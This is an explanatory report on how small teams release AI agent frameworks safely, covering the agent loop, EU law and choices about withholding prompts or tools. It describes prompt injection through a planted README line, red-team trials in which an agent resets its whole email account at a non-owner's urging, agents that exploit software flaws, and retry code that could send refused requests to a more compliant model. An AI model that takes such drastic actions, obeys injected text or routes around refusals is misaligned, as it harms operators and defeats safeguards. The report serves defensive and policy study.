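# How small labs and academic groups release autonomous agent code safely

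## What agent code is and who publishes it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model, a program trained to continue text, proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Agents can run commands on a computer, browse the web, edit files and send messages. The code that supplies the loop, tools, memory and permissions is called the agent framework. A framework need not contain a model, so people who have never trained a model can write and publish a framework. Many of them work alone, in university groups, on volunteer projects or at small companies.

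The largest AI developers have written safety policies for the models they train. A graduate student who publishes an agent framework on GitHub has not trained a model, so those policies don't cover the student's work. Yet the student has chosen which commands the agent may run without asking, which files it can reach and what people will read before installing it. The operator, the person or organisation that installs and runs the code, then makes further choices, often with less knowledge of how the software works. Releasing agent code safely depends largely on how a team with little money and no safety department handles its share of those choices.

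### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. When a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the front-page document of a code repository, Codex builds a longer text called the prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a description of the files and network access available, the name of the folder the user is working in and, last, the user's request. Codex sends the prompt over the internet to a server that runs the model.

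The model returns text. In Bolin's example, the text is a structured request to use one tool, the command line, to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it on the user's machine, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the server. The model may then request another command, perhaps one that writes to the file. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message, in this case that it has added the diagram, by which time the file on the user's disk has changed.

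An agent doesn't take much code. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes a coding agent as little more than a model, a set of instructions and some tools in a loop. The core of *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* is about 100 lines of Python. The package comes from the group behind SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software bugs, and it scored 74% on one version of that test with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Most of an agent's ability comes from the model, so a team of a few people can publish a very capable agent.

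Some frameworks also start the loop without a user. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people operate through chat apps, starts a round every 30 minutes by default so that the agent can work through a checklist. In their trial, the agents seldom used this feature and kept asking their owners for instructions.

The output of each command joins the prompt, so whoever wrote that output can address the model. This weakness in the loop matters at every later stage of a release. Suppose a stranger had added a line to the README telling AI tools to send the user's passwords to some web address. The model would receive that line in the same text as the user's request, and might act on it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in a web page, message or file that it was only meant to read. OpenAI's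 interface labels the parts of a prompt by role to indicate how much weight each should have. Unlike a file permission, a label only influences the model's response and cannot block an action. When Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, announced the project's current name in January 2026, he called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

Skills are add-ons, often written by strangers, that give an agent new instructions or tools. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* lists loading skills into the prompt among the steps before the model runs, so installing a skill puts someone else's text among the agent's instructions.

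A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, network addresses, credentials and computing resources a program can reach, regardless of how the model responds. If the model proposes a command that writes outside the permitted folders, the command fails. But a sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers the built-in command-line tool. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

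### Who can stop a bad command

Three parties share control over an agent: the company that provides the model, the author of the framework and the operator. A case from *Agents of Chaos* shows how they divide it. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, gave them email accounts and access to a chat server, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

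A researcher who did not own an agent named Ash asked it to keep a password secret and later to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. As the researcher kept pressing, Ash proposed resetting the entire email account, and did so after getting confirmation. It lost access to its own mail, and nobody had properly verified that the secret was gone.

The model provider could have made this less likely. Training affects how readily a model follows instructions from someone who is not in charge, and how readily it takes drastic action to fix a small problem. But the provider sees, at most, the text that the framework sends. It does not choose the tools, and it cannot tell whether a mailbox is a test account or holds ten years of somebody's correspondence. Control is divided even when one company supplies both the model and the framework. In Codex, OpenAI's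 server supplies the top-level system message, while the software on the user's machine determines the tools and the remaining instructions.

The framework author writes the code that turns text into action, and can have it inspect every request before anything runs. OpenClaw, for instance, lets a plug-in block a tool request, and a plug-in that runs afterwards cannot lift the block. The author also chooses the default settings but cannot make operators keep them. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted command-line access, which is not OpenClaw's default, and let outsiders talk to them, against the project's security advice. Their results are weak evidence about OpenClaw used as recommended, and better evidence of how easily an operator can depart from the recommendations. The author also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. The usual remedy is an advisory,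 a public notice of a security flaw, often with a CVE number (the common identifier for known flaws), but it helps only operators who read it and update.

The operator decides what the agent can access. An agent without access to a mailbox cannot reset it, whatever the model outputs. Written instructions are a much weaker control. When the team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when to stop. The owners spent several days refining the wording. In OpenClaw, the agent can also edit the files that hold its operating instructions.

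Shapira and colleagues define the provider and the owner (their word for the operator) as the parties that shape an agent's configuration, and do not treat the framework author as a separate party. This omission matters for a small team that publishes code because the framework's defaults and checks are the part of the system the team controls.

### An individual, a university group and a company

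OpenClaw is the extreme case of a personal project that outgrew its author. Steinberger, then working in Austria, made the first commit (a recorded change to the code) on 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026). The program began as Warelay, a WhatsApp gateway, and was later renamed Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic raised a trademark objection, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later, according to the project's own history. By then more than 100,000 GitHub users had starred the project, and Steinberger wrote in the naming announcement that it had grown far beyond what one person could maintain. He was adding volunteer maintainers and looking for a way to pay them. Two weeks later Willison counted 196,000 stars, 10,000 commits and 600 contributors. Stars measure attention rather than installations, but few software projects have attracted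 so much attention so quickly.

Steinberger said OpenClaw was costing him up to $10,000 a month in server bills, Fortune (2026) reported. In mid-February he announced on his blog, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would continue to support the project (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Critics asked whether a project built as an alternative to the big AI companies was selling out to one of them.

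The foundation, an American non-profit, followed in July 2026. OpenClaw's foundation announcement names its first full-time staff, six engineers and four people in operations, who work alongside the volunteers. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working at OpenAI, so the project's independence depends partly on OpenAI keeping its promise to respect it. The code remains under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it.

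OpenClaw had no full-time paid team for more than seven months, during which Nvidia and Microsoft both announced products built on it. The foundation now says that users create 4.5 million new agents a week, but it does not explain how it calculated this figure. Franzen (2026) notes in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that public excitement has cooled since a peak in March 2026. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, is aimed more at companies, with stronger sandboxing and finer permissions.

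Academic groups tend to publish agent code so that others can check and extend a paper. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming benchmarks. The release includes the program, prompts and experiment logs. To run it, users need keys to paid OpenAI and Anthropic accounts and must install Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. The README includes a warning that the agent executes untrusted code written by a model, and that this code could behave destructively even though malice is very unlikely. The repository has about 2,200 stars but only five commits, so it looks more like a supplement to the paper than a maintained product.

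One of the paper's authors, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, also worked on the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with researchers from those two institutions and the University of Oxford. Sakana AI put two versions of the code on GitHub. Given a broad topic in machine learning, the system generates ideas, reads the literature, writes and runs experiments, and drafts the paper. With the organisers' permission, Sakana AI submitted unedited papers written by the system to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the average threshold for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. This company release differs little from an academic one, because the partners are largely academic and the system is both a scientific result and software that strangers can run.

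### Why frontier safety frameworks do not reach this code

A frontier safety framework is a company policy, not software. It commits the company to test its new models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and to add protections before it trains or deploys models that have them. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These commitments apply to models. Steinberger in 2025 and the publishers of the Darwin Gödel Machine had no model to test, because their code calls someone else's model or one that the operator has downloaded. Much of the law on frontier AI similarly applies to models.

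The model's developer may have tested it thoroughly, but not with every set of tools and permissions that other people later attach. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, reports that almost all of them depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models and that individual developers often control only part of the system. It concludes that testing the model alone is insufficient, since the risk also depends on the tools and on how much the agent does without a human. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents in the survey had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The surveyed agents are well-known products, many from large companies, so the survey cannot show how individuals and university groups compare.

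Test results also go out of date. Sakana AI used an automated reviewer to grade papers that the AI Scientist wrote with different models, and the papers written with newer models scored higher. An operator who connects a newer model to old code therefore gets a more capable agent, even though the framework's author has changed nothing and may have stopped paying attention.

Some of the provider's protections also apply to other people's agents. How many depends on whether the agent calls a model on the provider's servers or runs a downloaded copy.

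| Safeguard | Model on the provider's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Present | Present at first, but anyone who holds the model can retrain it to weaken them |
| Filters on requests and responses | Present where the provider runs them | Absent unless the operator adds some |
| Monitoring and closure of accounts | Present, but limited to what passes through the server | Absent |
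| Sandbox and approval prompts from the provider's own agent | Absent unless the framework's author builds or borrows them | Absent unless the framework's author builds or borrows them |
| Results of safety tests | Apply to the model, not to the new tools around it | Apply to the original model, not to a retrained one |

Even the protections in the first two rows act on a single response, and the framework determines what happens next. In Strands Agents, another open-source framework, the loop ends when a safety filter blocks a response, and the documentation leaves the application's developer to handle that event. OpenClaw retries automatically when a model runs out of space halfway through a tool request, but excludes refusals from that retry. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* lists retries and fallback models among its framework's ordinary functions, and a developer could make a small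 change to code of that kind so that it sends a refused request to a more compliant model.

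## Which laws, contracts and academic rules apply

A small team has no frontier safety framework to follow, but laws, contracts and academic rules still apply to its releases. The most detailed rules are European laws, which cover software supplied in the European Union even when its author lives elsewhere. Under these laws, a team's duties depend mainly on whether it makes money from the code and what it intends the agent to do. American state laws on frontier AI apply only to developers above a certain scale, so they exclude small teams. Model providers, code-hosting sites, universities and conferences also set rules, and for a free research release these often require more work than the laws do.

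### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires disclosure that certain other systems are AI. According to the European Commission, developers can build most AI systems without additional legal obligations. An agent that tidies a programmer's files is one of these systems.

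It is unclear whether a framework published without a model is an AI system. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. In an agent, the model does the inferring, while the framework passes text back and forth and runs the commands, so on a literal reading a bare framework is not a system. Article 25 supports this reading. It requires companies that build high-risk systems to sign written agreements with the suppliers of their tools and components, but exempts people who publish such tools under a free licence. This suggests that lawmakers saw such code as part of a system.

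The case for calling a package an AI system is stronger when it works as soon as the operator pastes in an account key. Its author has chosen the model, written the instructions and put a name on the result, and so has arguably supplied a complete system with one part from another supplier. The Act does not settle the point, so a prudent team would treat a ready-to-run assistant as an AI system. It could more safely treat a library of parts as less than a full system.

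Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A lab that studies its own agent on its own machines is therefore outside the Act. The pre-release exemption ends when the lab has the agent negotiate with real sellers or releases it for other people to use. The exemption for purely scientific systems is hard to claim for a public repository, because the lab cannot know how others will use the code.

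*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's obligations apply much more often than AI researchers realise, and that the Act often does not account for how they work. Machine learning researchers normally publish code with their papers, so those working on agents run into this problem early. Exempt research must still meet recognised ethical and professional standards, according to a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) on AI Act Explorer.

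For a public release, the open-source exemption is more useful. Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 (banned practices) or Article 50 (transparency rules). A recital quoted in Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) describes open source as software that people can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute", so a system whose licence forbids certain uses may not qualify. Under another recital, the Act's open-source exceptions do not cover components that their authors monetise, including through paid support.

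Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its author intends, as shown in the instructions and promotional material. A general assistant becomes high-risk if its README recommends it for ranking job applicants. If an operator turns a general agent into a hiring tool, Article 25 makes the operator responsible as the provider. The high-risk rules are not yet in force because EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, even if the systems are released under a free licence.

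The EU AI Act's transparency rules are the ones most likely to apply to an ordinary agent. They have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*. The provider of a system intended to interact directly with people must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This matters more for an assistant that answers its owner's email than for a coding agent that talks only to its operator, because the people receiving the emails may not know that an AI wrote them. Lawyers can argue either way about whether the rule binds someone who gives the assistant away. The Act defines placing a system on the market as commercial supply, but its definition of putting a system into service does not mention commerce. Adding an automatic line that identifies the agent is easier than arguing about whether the rule applies.

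### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the EU's security law for products that connect to a device or network. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that the CRA covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but generally not web applications that they reach only through a browser. Most agent frameworks meet this condition because operators download them. Free projects usually fall outside the CRA, however, because it covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

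Charging for the software is a commercial activity. Under recital 15 of the law, published on EUR-Lex, it may also be commercial to give the software away to monetise another service, or to require users to hand over personal data for purposes beyond security, compatibility and interoperability. Corporate sponsorship and regular releases do not by themselves make a project commercial.

Support contracts and donations are harder to classify, because the recital is stricter than the guidance the Commission published on 27 July 2026. The recital treats charging more than cost for technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under the guidance, offering support, training or consultancy for a separate fee does not by itself place the software on the market. The recital also mentions donations that exceed costs, but the guidance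 accepts a donation link even then, unless people in effect have to donate to get the software or some of its functions. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) predicts that national authorities will treat the guidance as their reference point.

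The guidance assigns responsibility for a free project to whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases. A volunteer who sends a patch to someone else's project has no duties under the CRA, and a site such as GitHub doesn't take on any just by hosting the code.

A team of any size that supplies its software commercially is a manufacturer. From 11 December 2027 it must assess the product's security risks, keep technical documentation and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these requirements until someone substantially modifies them. Addleshaw Goddard notes that even a security update can be a substantial modification if it alters data flows or adds externally reachable interfaces in ways the original risk assessment did not foresee. Connecting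 an assistant to another chat service could do both, so agent projects may lose the exemption quickly.

The duty to report attacks began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the designated national security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also warn them of severe security incidents within 24 hours. Reliable evidence of a real attack triggers the duty to report a flaw, but a researcher's demonstration that an attack is possible does not. The CRA defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems to include prompt injection, so a manufacturer might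 have to report a real attack carried out through a poisoned web page.

The reporting period starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the official reporting platform does not record that moment for an exploited flaw, so the manufacturer has to keep its own evidence. The reporting duty continues even after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. Fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small and very small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for missing the 72-hour one.

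Between manufacturers and exempt authors, the CRA has a category called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The text in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* requires it to:

- write and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws;
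- cooperate with the authorities when they ask;
- report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development;
- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, such as a build server.

Stewards pay no fines for breaking these rules, as the European Commission confirms on its page about open source. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers them practical help in its *Stewards Playbook*.

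Authors who aren't subject to the CRA may still hear from companies that are. A manufacturer that builds a free framework into its product must check the framework's security, report any flaws it finds to the maintainer and share any fix it writes.

### Liability for defective products

The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products, expressly including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to the corrected text of EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

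The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. heise online's *Software providers beware* reports debate about how far this exclusion extends. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can be commercial, so charging no money is not always enough to qualify. A recital reproduced by Lexaris also treats "the mere source code of software" as information, to which product liability should not apply. A team would be unwise to rely on that phrase, because many agent frameworks are written in Python, where the source code is the program the operator runs, and a court could well treat a repository with installation instructions as software.

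The same recital counts hosted software as a product, unlike the CRA. A company that offers its agent only through a browser can therefore avoid most CRA duties but still be liable for damage the agent causes.

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of data that the person does not use for work. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, that person may have a claim. A company has no claim under this directive if an agent wipes its customer database. Someone whose agent sends money to a fraudster generally has no claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

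A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. The warranty disclaimers in open-source licences such as MIT will not defeat an injured person's claim against a commercial supplier. If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective, so a breach of the CRA could make a claim easier to win. When a small company sells a software component, a customer that builds it into its own product can agree not to recover compensation from the company. National negligence law still applies to everyone, including people who write free software.

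### American laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and imposes its audit requirement on large frontier developers.

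Writing a framework around someone else's model involves none of those training operations, and most small teams earn little or nothing. The only unclear case is a team that retrains a very large downloaded model. California counts the original training as well as later fine-tuning, so someone could argue that the team's modified version exceeds the limit. Even then, a team below the revenue threshold would avoid the heaviest duties.

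These laws leave ordinary American law in place, including the law against breaking into computers. Voluntary standards, such as Singapore's framework for AI agents, add no legal duties of their own.

### Terms of model providers and code-hosting sites

Most agents call a model through an account with its provider, and the account holder has accepted the provider's terms. This is usually the operator, who supplies the API key. The terms also bind the framework's author when they use their own account, typically during development and testing.

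OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit using their models to attack computer systems without authorisation. They also restrict the use of model outputs to build competing models, so a research group should check this clause before publishing agent transcripts for others to train on. Terms for consumer subscriptions can differ from terms for developer accounts, so an author who lets operators sign in with a chat subscription has to check both. Providers also prohibit attempts to get around their safeguards, which makes it risky to release code that automatically rephrases and resends refused requests. An operator who runs such code could lose their account, even if someone else wrote it.

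With a downloaded model, the model's licence takes the place of the provider's terms, and some of these licences prohibit particular uses.

GitHub's acceptable use policies allow people to publish dual-use material, which can serve both attack and defence, for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. A lab can therefore host an agent there that tests networks for weaknesses, even though criminals could use it too. GitHub assumes good intentions, but it prohibits using the site to directly support an unlawful attack, for instance to deliver malware or control infected machines. If attackers abuse a dual-use project very widely, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in and only as a last resort by removing the project. It asks people who publish potentially harmful code to describe the danger in the README or the code's comments, and to give a contact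 for abuse reports in SECURITY.md, the file that explains how to report security problems.

### University ethics review and conference rules

University ethics boards review research on people, and few examine software releases. US rules require review when a study obtains information about living individuals by interacting with them, or uses identifiable private information about them. Publishing an agent framework meets neither condition, but testing an agent on real people's inboxes or letting it write to strangers may meet both.

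Two cases suggest that a board's decision offers limited protection. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel to see whether the maintainers would notice the flaws. The university's board decided that this was not research on human subjects. When the maintainers found out, they stopped accepting contributions from the whole university in April 2021, and the researchers withdrew their paper. At the University of Zurich, researchers used language models to post more than 1,000 comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its members. A faculty ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in 2025, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

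Conferences can reject a paper, so their questions carry more weight with academic authors. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission. In the 2025 version, authors must state whether they provide their code, whether they discuss possible harms, and what safeguards they have put in place for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the web. The safeguards question covers only data and models, so a group releasing an agent framework could truthfully answer that it does not apply, though the broader question about harms still does.

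USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, requires authors to share their code and data by default and to justify anything they withhold. They must also write an ethics discussion that considers the people the work could affect and the decisions to do the research and to publish it. Reviewers can raise ethical objections even if a university board has approved the work. A team with a dangerous agent therefore has to justify to the reviewers either releasing the code or withholding it.

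### Three cases

**A doctoral student's free repository.** A student in Munich publishes an agent that reads and answers email. The code has an MIT licence, operators supply their own model accounts, and the page has a donation link. The student has no obligations under the CRA, because the software is not on the market and an individual cannot be a steward. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* explains the rule on stewards. The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply either. If a company later builds the agent into a product, that company is liable for defects in the product. The university could become a steward if it took over long-term maintenance of code that companies rely on, but releasing code as a supplement to a paper is not enough.

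The AI Act's research exemptions cover the student while building the agent and testing it privately. After release, the open-source exemption applies instead, subject to the same doubt about Article 50 as for any agent that writes to strangers. The student should make the agent identify itself in its messages and ask the ethics board before testing it on real correspondents. No statute requires the student to register or file anything, but someone harmed by the agent could still bring a negligence claim.

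A non-profit foundation like OpenClaw's maintains a free agent framework with money from companies that build products on it. The EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) does not treat a non-profit's development of free software as commercial if the organisation spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit objectives. However, under recital 19, regular funding or code from companies that integrate the software is evidence that it is intended for commercial use, which makes the foundation a steward.

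Lawyers and advisers disagree about when the foundation must start reporting exploited flaws. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* dates the whole of Article 24 from 11 December 2027. Sorena, a compliance vendor, says the steward's reporting duty became relevant on 11 September 2026, because it refers to the manufacturers' duty that began that day. A notice in NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that "all entities" must now report. The later date fits the text better. Article 14, which applies from September 2026, binds only manufacturers on its own. Article 24 extends it to stewards but does not apply until December 2027. Since no fines are at stake, the foundation would lose little by reporting now. The Product Liability Directive does not apply as long as the foundation's activity stays non-commercial. If the foundation began selling a supported edition, it would become the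 manufacturer of that edition under both the directive and the Cyber Resilience Act.

An eight-person start-up might give away its agent framework and charge for a version that runs on its own servers. The paid version is not a product under the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) if customers use it only through a browser. If the company also supplies a desktop program that cannot work without those servers, the program is a product and the servers are part of it.

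The free download is harder to classify. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance treats free software as placed on the market when its supplier uses it to monetise other products or services. But the guidance also says that a free "community version" almost identical to a paid one is not on the market, and that a company offering both has only a steward's duties for the free one. The start-up could argue that its customers pay for servers and that the download is a community version. A regulator could reply that the free code exists to sell the hosting. The start-up's argument is reasonable if the download works fully without the paid service, but weak if the program steers users towards that service. Until an authority or court decides, the start-up should plan to meet a manufacturer's duties for the download, including the reporting deadlines already in force.

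OSADL interprets the definition of a steward as excluding all manufacturers. But Greenbone, a security company that sells products built on its own open-source project, accepts a manufacturer's duties for its commercial products and a steward's duties for its community work. The guidance supports Greenbone's approach because it treats the free and paid versions separately.

The other two European laws apply more clearly to the hosted agent. The Product Liability Directive applies in full from its start date in December, and the terms of service cannot exclude it. Under the AI Act, the start-up is the provider of the hosted agent and cannot safely rely on the open-source exemption, so an agent that writes to outsiders must disclose that it is AI. The start-up also holds the account with the model provider, so if the model provider closes that account because of one customer's abuse, every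 other customer loses the service.

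## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

Laws and hosting rules rarely specify what a team should leave out of a repository, so the team mostly decides for itself. It cannot undo a release once others have copied the code. By February 2025, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for writing machine learning papers, and deleting the original would not have removed them. Instead of keeping an agent private, a team with doubts about full release can leave out the most dangerous prompts or tools, share them only with people who ask, delay release until it has warned those affected, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses.

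### Full release

When Sakana AI launched the AI Scientist in 2024, it published the code and full experimental results. The system could produce a paper for about $15. The company warned that people might use it to flood conferences with submissions and overload reviewers, or to conduct unethical research. It also warned that the system could accidentally create dangerous viruses or poisons if someone gave it access to an automated biology lab.

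Full release lets anyone reproduce the experiments, and outsiders have extended the system to other fields. The README in a public copy of the first version, *The AI Scientist*, lists contributed templates for modelling infectious diseases, quantum chemistry and earthquake prediction. Sakana AI accepts these templates but does not maintain them, so people now use the system in fields where its developers have not tested it.

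Full release also prevents none of the misuse that the company described, because people who download the code can skip the precautions that the developers took in their own workshop trial. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers obtained approval from a university ethics board, told reviewers that some submissions came from an AI, and let them opt out of reviewing those papers. They also planned the withdrawal in advance because they did not want to set a precedent before the field had agreed on rules for disclosure.

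For other people's papers, the company relied on disclosure, saying at launch that authors must mark papers and reviews that are substantially AI-generated. Sources disagree on whether the licence requires this. In a personal blog post, *AI Scientist-v2*, Yell describes a custom licence on the second version that legally obliges users to disclose AI authorship. But Lu and colleagues state in *Nature* that both versions are under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such duty. The README of the public copy doesn't mention disclosure either. Users are bound by the terms attached to the copy they received, so someone who received the code under Apache terms keeps them even if the company later changes the licence.

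A disclosure clause would be hard to enforce. In the workshop trial, reviewers who knew that some papers were machine-written still gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. If a stranger submitted such a paper without disclosing its origin, Sakana AI would have to notice the paper and prove that its code had produced it. The conference would be harmed but could not sue under the licence, because only the copyright holder could do that.

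### Leaving out prompts or tools

Academic work on agents that break into computers offers the clearest examples of partial release. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent to attack systems through flaws publicly known but not yet repaired on the target. They reproduced 15 such flaws in a sandbox and gave the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, the public description of each. It exploited 13 of them at least once in five attempts, and 40% of all attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. Nine other models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none.

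"LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities" describes the researchers' method but omits the agent's prompt for ethical reasons, and they offered to share it on request. The paper still includes most of what a stranger would need to rebuild the agent. It names the public framework and lists the agent's tools, which included a browser, a terminal and web search. The agent took 91 lines of code. The prompt was 1,056 tokens long, perhaps a page and a half, and encouraged the agent to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. A programmer who has built agents before could probably write a working substitute for it in a few days.

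Withholding the prompt protects very little if the agent is as simple as Fang and colleagues report, but it makes more sense if much of the skill went into the prompt. In that case, the figure of 91 lines understates the work involved. Their main experiments varied the model and whether the agent saw the description of the flaw, so they do not show how much the prompt contributed.

Withholding the prompt also makes the result harder to check. The agent could search the web, so an outsider would need the prompt and full transcripts to tell whether it worked out each attack or found a finished one online. Anyone who writes a substitute prompt and gets a lower success rate cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the new prompt is worse.

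Other papers in this area also held material back. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) withholds detailed steps, citing the custom in computer security of describing an attack's general method without releasing specific code. The researchers told OpenAI their findings before publication. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), which covers flaws the agents were not told about, withholds both code and prompts because OpenAI asked the researchers to keep their agents confidential. A model provider may understand the risks better than a university group, but it also has a commercial interest in how the public sees its model. A group that receives such a request should ask for the reasons and for a date to reconsider it.

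Withholding an agent's tools can prevent more misuse than withholding its prompt. A collection of tested attack programs tuned to particular products may take an outsider months to recreate. The team can still publish the agent loop, the logging code and a few harmless example tools. These would let other researchers study how the agent plans, but not reproduce its success rate against real targets.

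### Access on request and delayed release

Sharing material on request stops casual downloads and gives the team a record of who has it. But someone has to judge each applicant, and a small team has few ways to check that a stranger is who they say they are. It may favour people at well-known universities, while a capable researcher elsewhere gets no reply. The arrangement also tends to lapse when the student who ran it graduates. Recipients can pass the material on, and people who are refused can still try to rebuild it from the paper. Giving conference reviewers confidential access avoids some of these problems, but it helps only with checking the work before publication.

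Delayed release suits a team that has found flaws in other people's software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., May 2026) reports tests of 16 attacks on four open-source assistants. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot, although a few did not apply to every assistant. The researchers informed the developers of all four. They plan to publish every attack test, the software that runs them and setup instructions for the assistants, but only after a journal or conference accepts the paper.

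The researchers justify the release by arguing that the attack methods were already public and that developers need working tests to see whether their protections hold. The argument is convincing for this material. Many of the tests are ordinary requests sent through a chat app, and the paper outlines each one in a line or two, so withholding the code would do little to protect victims. The tests are also less useful to an attacker than the main results suggest. Those results used a downloadable Qwen model, and when the researchers switched OpenClaw to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without adapting the tests, only five of the 16 worked. An attacker would have to adapt the rest, while a maintainer could immediately use the whole set to check each new version of an assistant.

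The timing is harder to defend, because a conference's schedule has no connection with how long the developers need to repair their software. No reasonable delay would be long enough to fix some of these weaknesses. For example, all four assistants put trusted instructions and text from strangers into the same prompt, and changing that means redesigning the assistants.

When a flaw can be fixed quickly, delaying publication protects people until the fix exists, and other researchers only have to wait. But operators also have to install the fix. Fang and colleagues' agent did best on flaws with public descriptions, and such flaws endanger anyone who has not yet updated. A team releasing a working attack should therefore give operators time to update after the fix appears.

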